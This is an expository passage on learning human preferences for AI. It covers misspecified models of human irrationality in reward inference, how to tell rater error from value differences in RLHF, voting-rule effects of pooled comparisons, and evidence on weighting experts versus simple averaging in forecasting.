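Chan, Critch and Dragan also measured how much the learner's model of the demonstrator matters. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. When the learner knew the kind and degree, seven of the eight revealed the reward better than rational behaviour did in at least one setting. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner learned almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them gave the learner as much information as narrowing the four reward functions to two.

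By contrast, a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For instance, a short-sighted person stops at a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further on. A learner that assumes only random errors infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

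The learner's model of irrationality didn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, a learner given the kind of irrationality but not its degree did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showing that, with unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to optimal behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other. Doctors who usually prescribe antibiotics for colds don't meet that condition.

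In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be for a learner to infer a person's reward function. Their first theorem shows that if actions vary continuously, then for any dataset and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's predictions at exactly the actions in the dataset, and Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

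Their second theorem gives a guarantee for better-behaved models:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The divergence is between the assumed choices and the person's real ones, and c is a positive constant. The main condition is that the log of each choice probability curves downwards, by at least an amount set by c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once increasing some reward has made an action less likely to be chosen, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Halving the divergence then halves the bound on the error.

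Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the researchers shifted their assumed model of the player from a near-optimal pilot towards the real players.

This result is useful to anyone who can improve a model of human error, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The theorem measures the distance between the model and the person under the true reward function, which the learner doesn't know. It also assumes that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely. In the game, the researchers built the better model from the same players' recorded flights.

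The Boltzmann-rational model also goes wrong when people repeat their mistakes. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a commuter takes the longer route A four days in a row. The standard model, told that she wants the shortest route, still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats every choice as a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead:

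P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Each observed choice now changes the probabilities of the person's later ones, so the model soon predicts route A.

In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the standard model predicted real players' moves no better than random guessing. After less than three minutes of data from a player, the new model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of people. Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward function and left inferring it to later work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be used to infer the reward when it is unknown. Even with a good model of habits, inferring the reward would still be difficult, because a consistent mistake looks just like a preference. An observer who didn't know that the commuter wanted the shortest route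 could reasonably conclude that she likes route A.

### How much a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring aims without assumptions, and none of the earlier approaches attempts that.

| Approach | What it assumes in order to separate aims from errors |
|---|---|
| Pooling all raters | Raters share an aim, and their errors are random, so the better option wins more often |
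| Weighting by reliability | Raters share an aim and err independently, and either most are better than chance or the developer has trusted answers |
| Learning from mistakes | The learner knows each rater's β, and errors become rarer as the reward gap widens |
| Comparing demonstrators of unequal skill | Somebody knows how far each demonstrator falls short, or mistakes follow a known pattern, and a baseline or known gap excludes flat and reversed rewards |
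| Watching improvement | The person's aim stays fixed, and she learns by a method that on the whole moves her towards it |

A defender can reply that such assumptions are modest and often true. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. Experiments by Shah and colleagues support this, because assuming that people are roughly competent was enough to turn useless rewards into fairly good ones.

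There is also evidence from large-scale use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a team that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But choosing a route is the kind of narrow task that Christiano made an exception for. Rawat and Rust also describe economists who inferred Danes' preferences about cars. By treating what people buy as what they want, the economists calculated that lowering taxes on new cars and raising them on petrol would make most citizens better off.

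Most of the assumptions in the table restrict the planner, but a learner can also restrict the reward function. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that people value many things as means to other things. For example, someone may value a flu vaccination because it prevents illness. A learner that knows some of a person's values can then predict others, including her feelings about events she has never considered. This assumption counts against the copying reading, which rewards each action separately and not as a means to anything else. But it doesn't correct for false beliefs, because a doctor who wrongly thinks that antibiotics cure colds also values them as a means to health.

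A learner could account for false beliefs by assuming that people's choices come closer to their aims when they know more of the relevant facts. Without this assumption, the shift towards the guideline answer among Bangalore participants who read an explanatory note is only more behaviour, which a planner that reacts to notes can explain under any reward function. The assumption makes the shift evidence that the original preference was partly a mistake. It can fail if the wording of a note sways people more than its content, or if someone selects true facts to mislead them. It also doesn't help when nobody knows the relevant facts.

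## The case that raters differ in values and not only in skill

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may value different things. Suppose a patient with incurable cancer asks a chatbot what to do next. One answer recommends more chemotherapy, which may give her extra months, and the other recommends comfort care at home. Two raters who know the same facts can choose differently because one cares more about how long she lives and the other about how she spends the time. Pooling and reliability weighting both assume that raters share an aim, so they treat any disagreement as a mistake by at least one rater. A learner that scores raters by how often they agree with the rest will give a low score to whichever rater is in the minority.

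### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers about cancer care. In 50 pairs, one answer contains a factual error, and all ten raters pick the correct one. In the other 50, one answer favours a longer life and the other favours comfort. Seven raters always choose longer life and three always choose comfort, but neither group is making a mistake.

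The simplified version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm, with one accuracy per rater, starts from the vote shares, so it gives the majority's answer a probability of 100% on the factual pairs and 70% on the others. The estimated accuracy is then 85% for the seven raters and 65% for the three. After one more round, the estimates are almost exactly 100% and 50%. The algorithm gives zero weight to a rater with 50% accuracy, so it treats the three careful raters as if they were flipping coins, even on the factual pairs, where they were right every time.

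If 70 of the 100 pairs had been about values, the three raters would have scored 30%, and the algorithm would have counted their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Estimating a separate reliability for each kind of question would restore their influence on factual questions, but it would rate them as wrong on every values question and reverse those votes, adding them to the majority.

### Asking the same question twice

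A developer can distinguish random error from unusual values by showing raters some of the same pairs again a week later.

| Rater | Agrees with the estimated right answer | Repeats own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Member of the consistent minority | 50% | 100% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% |

A rater who chose at random would give the same answers on all 20 repeated pairs only about once in a million tries. The repeated pairs should include some clear choices, because even attentive raters may change their minds about answers they find equally good.

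Ghafouri and colleagues propose building such checks into RLHF by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest weighting raters by self-consistency, which would leave the three comfort-minded raters at full weight.

They also propose splitting the variance in ratings into two parts:

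variance of ratings = artefact variance + preference variance

Artefact variance comes from raters who contradict themselves, and preference variance comes from raters who are each consistent but differ from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a formula that splits the variance in ratings into these two parts, but they don't estimate either one. Suppose half the raters score an answer around 80 out of 100 and half around 40, and each rater's own scores have a standard deviation of 10 from one occasion to the next. The artefact variance is 100 and the preference variance is 400, so a fifth of the total is artefact.

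Some real raters are very inconsistent. In PRISM, one participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these cases, nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

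Their finding about harm ratings is harder to interpret. Raters in the PluriHarms dataset never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. But someone who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others are serious will also give varied ratings within that theme. Removing "inconsistent" raters by this measure could therefore remove people with more permissive views, which is the error that consistency checks are supposed to prevent. However, demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the measure doesn't seem to single out any obvious group.

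Consistency rules out random error, but it doesn't prove that a rater has different values. A rater who firmly believes that antibiotics cure colds will give the same answer next week. So will one who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive", as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Telling raters the relevant fact or rewording the instructions may help distinguish these errors from differences in values, since a false belief or a misreading should change more readily than a value.

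### What pooling does with hidden differences

Few preference datasets repeat questions, and a reward model's input usually doesn't include who gave each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from that input, such as a rater's income or reading of the instructions. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If information about the grants annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1 unit each, and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 units each, the average benefit is 3.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour the response without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

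Pooling ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating a random rival. When raters differ in values, this works as a voting rule, though the developer may never have meant to choose one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can improve the fit, which requires that the answer's real and predicted average win rates be equal:

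average over rivals z of P(y beats z) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

Under Borda count, an option that beats every other option head to head can still lose, as in Xing's example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures. It can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

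| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Most raters put A first, yet the reward model scores B highest because it ranks answers by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that this method favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. If developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, as many do, the model instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first. This seemingly technical step in preparing the data therefore determines which group of raters gets its favourite answer.

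A's supporters could also win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that pooling gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding C to the comparisons changes the winner, even though nobody ranks C first and even if C is just B with a spelling mistake. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns, and proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

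Some reward models can reverse a preference that every rater holds. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. All comparisons have to share one set of weights, so the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a way of fitting such models that violates basic voting principles less often than the standard method.

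### What comparisons cannot reveal

A different voting rule wouldn't recover how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of even two raters from their pooled choices, however many choices there are. For example, two raters with a β of 1 who each prefer A to B by 1 choose A 73% of the time. If one instead prefers A by 10 and the other prefers B by 0.15, they still choose A 73% of the time overall, but their average preference for A is 4.9 rather than 1.

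*Distributional Preference Learning* identifies one case in which pooling ranks answers by their average value. Raters' departures from that average must be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. Information about Pell Grants doesn't meet this condition because raters differ about it far more than about most other content.

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss of average utility is unavoidable, and they compared methods by their worst cases. The best method in their analysis is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival model. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives a mixture of all three answers. For large β, the best achievable average utility can be about β/2 times what this method achieves, and at least β times what standard RLHF achieves. If the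 developer also limits how far the model may move from its starting point, the ratio for RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

Votes between two answers split evenly if everyone is indifferent, but also if the population is divided into two equal and firmly opposed camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't separate these cases, but under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common each is. A developer could then decide whether to maximise average satisfaction or to favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes. Another option is to fit a separate reward model to each rater or group, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each of these models has less data to learn from, so Park and colleagues have them share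 most of their structure.

Even when nobody recorded who the raters were, a developer can detect that the ratings depend on something missing from the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Its test data mixed comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. Another version, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, ranked the harmful reply higher for 13% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. But a wide range of scores can come from raters' errors or from differences in their values, and the range doesn't show which is responsible.

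### Who is an expert about values?

A developer who finds two consistent camps of raters might ask whether one is the better judge. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the competent judges of two pleasures are the people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more valuable, and if they disagree, the majority decides. The equivalent in RLHF would be to screen raters for experience of both options and then give equal weight to everyone who qualifies.

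David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives a longer list of requirements for a true judge of art: good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and no prejudice. Hume holds that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of beauty. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key serves as an anchor item because it shows, independently of anyone's taste, that the two men had noticed something real, but it doesn't show how much a hint of leather should count against a wine.

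A common objection to Mill is that he can disqualify anyone who disagrees with him. He knew that people familiar with "higher" pleasures often choose lower ones, and he replied that they had lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. Experience of one way of life may change how a person experiences another, so perhaps nobody compares the two fairly. In the cancer example, no patient can experience both a death after chemotherapy and a death under comfort care, so nobody meets Mill's standard.

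Hume's account seems circular if we recognise good judges by the works they admire and good works by who admires them. His defenders answer that we can check judges for practice and prejudice separately. In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised a different problem, asking why someone who is happy with lesser works should care what ideal critics enjoy. Hume himself accepted that some differences are nobody's fault, such as a young reader's preference for Ovid and an older one's for Tacitus, but standard reliability estimators don't allow for such differences.

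### Letting participants judge which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for wise values without naming any experts in advance. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The other two were about a boy who refuses to do his homework and the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021.

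A GPT-4 chatbot asked participants what an AI should consider in its reply. When they offered slogans, it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own. It then summarised each person's value on a card as a list of things to attend to, such as whether the girl knows someone with more life experience who could help her.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages, which scores a value highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, A's support over B also counts towards D.

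To test whether this brings out expertise, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value in one scenario, and 78% of the 60 conversations produced other values.

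When the researchers showed participants where their values sat in the graph, 89% thought the position was fair. However, GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to the storytelling, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in which people move in the opposite direction and seeing whether participants reject them. Participants also judged changes they might never have gone through, whereas Mill would have required experience of both values.

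### Questions with a shared aim

People who model expertise can reply that most questions aren't like the one about abortion. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine wants the correct one, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. On such questions, treating a wrong answer as a minority value would harm users, including those who share the rater's mistake. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that voting theorists designed their principles for cases without an obvious right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that the usual assumptions are plausible when one answer is clearly better.

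A developer who treated the Bangalore participants' preference for antibiotics as a value would give patients what they chose instead of what they wanted.

But the reply applies to fewer questions than it seems to. For example, two programs can pass the same tests while one runs faster and the other is easier to read. Two doses can both be medically acceptable while one relieves more pain and the other leaves the patient more alert.

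### Scoring facts and values separately

Many questions, like the one about cancer treatment, mix fact and value. Suppose the patient would live six months in reasonable health with comfort care. With chemotherapy she would live nine months, but would be too ill to leave her bed for four of them. Let w be how much a bedridden month is worth to her compared with a good one. Then

value of chemotherapy = 5 + 4w

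value of comfort care = 6

Chemotherapy is better for a patient if her w is above 0.25. A patient with a w of 0.8 is right to choose it, and one with a w of 0 is right to refuse it.

A rater with a w of 0 might wrongly believe that chemotherapy would let the patient live for 12 months, with the same four months in bed. This rater would expect eight good months and choose chemotherapy. A learner given only the choice can't distinguish this rater from one who knows the facts and has a w of 0.8.

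Asking two questions would separate them. The first is how long the patient would live with each treatment. The developer can check the answers against clinical trials or weight them by the raters' reliability. The second is how many bedridden months the rater would accept in exchange for one good month. The developer can check whether raters give the same answer when asked again, but has no reason to penalise those who disagree with the majority. Combining the correct survival times with the mistaken rater's own w gives comfort care, which is what that rater would have wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend collecting separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness instead of one overall judgement.

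An oncologist's overall choice depends on both her knowledge of survival times and her own w, so giving that choice extra weight would also give her values extra weight. Asking about the two separately also lets the developer give extra weight only to her answer about survival times.

Differences in skill and differences in values are sometimes hard to distinguish. To score how harmful a request about a nuclear reactor is, a rater must use technical knowledge to guess what the instructions would make possible, and then decide how bad that would be. In PluriHarms, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for essentially the same sabotage in different words. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the rater misunderstood the technical terms or had no settled view of the harm.

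People may not have a settled w either. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that people often construct a preference while answering, and that they choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate. If a patient's answers imply a w of 0.1 under one wording and 0.5 under another, even perfect knowledge of the survival times won't show which treatment she prefers.

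## Does weighting by expertise beat a simple average?

Even after facts are separated from values, somebody has to combine different people's estimates of the facts, such as how long a patient would live with chemotherapy. Forecasters have faced this problem for decades, and they can check their estimates against later outcomes, which usually isn't possible with preference data. Their results mostly favour weighting people by skill over a simple average, but the gains are often modest, and some weights that look sensible do worse than equal weights.

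### What it costs to estimate weights

In 2004 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages of forecasts outperform sophisticated combinations. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, the usual explanation is that estimating the weights loses more accuracy than perfect weights would gain, as Dawes's results suggested. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showing that an estimated weight can be further from the ideal weight than an equal weight is.

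If two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, each forecaster's ideal weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. The table gives approximate figures calculated from this rule, with the better forecaster's typical error set to 1.

| Weaker forecaster's typical error | Ideal weight on the better forecaster | Cut in squared error from ideal weights | Past forecasts per person before estimated weights break even |
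|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55% | 1% | 110 |
| 1.2 | 59% | 3% | 30 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 15% | 6 |

When people differ little in skill, weighting them by expertise requires a long track record and barely improves on a simple average. This may often be true of professional economists, who mostly see the same data. Small gains are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same forecasts, the randomness in those forecasts can easily hide any difference due to the weights.

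### Cooke's classical model

Specialists who estimate rare hazards seem to differ far more. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way of weighting their estimates, which he calls the classical model. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the study's questions, plus some anchor items from the same field whose true values the expert doesn't know. The expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for each quantity, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The model calculates two scores.

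The first is statistical accuracy. If an expert gives honest, well-judged numbers, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low number, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high. The score is the probability that an expert who met this standard would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. With ten anchor items, an expert whose four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values scores 0.68, while an overconfident expert whose ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.0018.

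The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the weighted panel its best score. They then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

The accuracy score affects the product much more than the informativeness score does. The overconfident expert above would need an informativeness score almost 400 times the other expert's to get the same weight. In practice, the method often gives one expert all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them the most common version of the method gave the same result as the single best expert.

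### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with this record. The researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and judged the results by the same score that determines the weights.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one anchor item at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing item. The weighted panel beat the simple average in 9 of 14 studies. At least that many wins would happen by chance about one time in five.

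Cooke objected that leaving out one item biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Both experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails a probability of only 32%, so it scores worse when tested on the missing tail. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way.

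In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the anchor items in half and used one half to set the weights and the other to test them. Later researchers used many more splits.

| Test | Studies | Wins for weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one item at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke, halves, each predicting the other | 13 | 20 of 26 runs |
| Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014), all possible splits | 62 | 45 |
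| Colson and Cooke, weights set on 80% of items | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, same method with more studies | 49 | 42 |

The last row comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) and includes the studies in the row above it. Cooke wrote or co-wrote three of these five tests, and all of them use studies run with his method. Still, luck is unlikely to explain 42 wins out of 49.

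The size of the gain is less impressive. In Colson and Cooke's study, the weighted panel's combined score was 3.4 times the equally weighted panel's on the questions used to set the weights, but 1.4 times on new ones. All of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. Cooke and colleagues report that on new questions, weighted panels averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy and equally weighted ones 0.54. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so the loss is small, but someone who cares more about statistical accuracy than narrow ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights.

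Weighting also adds little to single-number predictions. Cooke and colleagues found that the simple average of experts' middle estimates had a typical error 1.65 times that of the weighted panel and 1.46 times that of a panel that averaged the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

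### Whether differences in skill last

These weights are useful only if the experts who did well on the anchor items also do well on other questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling each panel 1,000 times. A scrambled "expert" gets one real expert's answer to the first question, perhaps another's to the second, and so on. If the differences between experts were luck, the average accuracy of a real panel should exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

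Weighting helped most when a panel had an excellent expert. If the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, the weighted panel scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted panel on new questions. Otherwise it scored only 1.2 times as high.

Critics doubt that a typical study has enough anchor items to identify that expert. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. This is a good objection to drawing fine distinctions between experts. But in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's accuracy score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst's, and ten items are enough to detect a difference that large.

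Panels of language models give similar results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), majority votes and equal averages were competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the panel included noisy models. One weight per model worked well if the model's quality was stable across subjects. Otherwise, separate weights for each subject worked better.

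### Scoring people by what they add

A person's past accuracy may be a poor guide to how much they improve a group's forecast. If nearly everyone gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, past scores barely distinguish between people, and a forecaster can look skilled by choosing easy questions. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) therefore score each person by how much worse the crowd's average forecast would be without them.

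Suppose nine people give an event a 60% chance, a tenth gives it 90%, and it happens. The crowd's average is 63%, which earns 86.3 points out of 100 on the method's scale. Without the tenth person, the average would be 60%, worth 84 points, so that person contributed 2.3 points. Each of the others contributed about −0.25 points, even though they also thought the event more likely than not, because removing any one of them would raise the crowd's average slightly. The method averages each person's contributions over many events, drops everyone whose average is negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their average contribution.

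Budescu and Chen tested weighting by expertise on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. They used the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, and predicted each event with weights calculated from the other events. Under their scoring rule, someone who always said 50% would score 75.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution, positive contributors only | 88.3 |
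| Simple average of positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Simple average of everyone | 83.7 |
| Weighted by past accuracy, best 220 people only | 80.1 |
| Weighted by past accuracy, everyone | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the distance between the simple average and a perfect score. Most of this gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting by past accuracy did worse than the simple average. Contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events, though they did worse on economic questions.

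A second test used professional forecasts of European inflation and growth over 12 years. The weights raised the average score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0. On growth, neither method beat treating every outcome as equally likely, so the forecasters showed little expertise on that subject. Skill also didn't transfer well between the two subjects, as 41% of the forecasters made the crowd's forecasts better on one and worse on the other.

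A contribution score is an imperfect measure of expertise. About a fifth of the inflation forecasters scored worse than that uninformed baseline on their own but still improved the crowd's forecast on average. They may have known something the others missed, but a forecaster who always guesses too high can also improve the forecast of a crowd that usually guesses too low. Giving that forecaster a large weight becomes a mistake once the crowd's bias changes.

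### Averaging a small select group

If choosing people matters more than weighting them, a developer can rank the candidates, keep the best few and average their answers equally. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an early draft of a paper published in 2014, recommends groups of three to six. Keeping only the top person is risky. Among about 50 economists whose forecasts appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005. For the next half-year, his growth and inflation forecasts ranked 34th and 32nd.

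Mannes and colleagues ranked people by past performance and averaged the judgments of a small group of the top-ranked people. They used about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices from laboratory experiments, and 28,000 forecasts by economists between 1969 and 2009. The small group's average beat the top-ranked person almost every time and was often more accurate than the whole crowd's average. The published version of the paper recommends a group of about five people.

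A small group works because averaging has diminishing returns. If errors are independent, averaging five equally good people cuts the typical error by 55%, and averaging 50 cuts it by 86%. The extra 45 people help if they are as good as the first five, but can hurt if they are much worse. A group of five also works despite some mistakes in the ranking, because its members only need to be better than average.

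Budescu and Chen found a similar pattern in the inflation forecasts. A simple average of the six people with the highest contributions scored 62.6, better than weighting all the positive contributors, while groups of fewer than three did worse than the full crowd. But they chose six because it scored best in these same results, so a developer who chose that number in advance should expect a smaller gain.

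Soll said in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the method is for cases where there are perhaps 30, 40 or 100 people to ask. Large annotation projects have pools of this size, though each comparison usually goes to only a few raters. A developer could use the ranking to choose those raters.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took selection much further. Its forecasters won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, on predicting world events. The project used track records to pick a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke describe this as giving zero weight to 98% of participants. The win is strong evidence that track records identify skill, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the project also trained forecasters and put them in teams.

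Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), including Mellers and Tetlock, applied contribution weights to data from a multiyear tournament of this kind. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, 15 contributors and 40 practice questions were enough to score 94 out of 100 in simulations, and the weights work best when training or teamwork has already created some expertise in the crowd.

Some improvements that appear to come from better weights come from ignoring old forecasts. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the simple average of all forecasts had an error score of 0.331 on 54 questions, where lower is better and chance would give 0.465. Averaging only the most recent 30% of forecasts reduced the error to 0.276, and the platform's full algorithm reduced it to 0.245. So almost two thirds of the full algorithm's improvement came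 from ignoring old forecasts, which requires no judgement about who is skilled.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods need past scores. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a rule that can find a knowledgeable minority without such scores. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

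Suppose raters say whether antibiotics cure a cold, and 65% say yes. Those who say yes predict on average that 88% of people will agree with them. Those who say no know that the misconception is common, and predict that 73% will say yes. The average prediction is

0.65 × 88% + 0.35 × 73% = 83%

Only 65% actually said yes, so "yes" is less popular than expected and "no" is more popular. The rule picks "no", although a majority vote would pick "yes".

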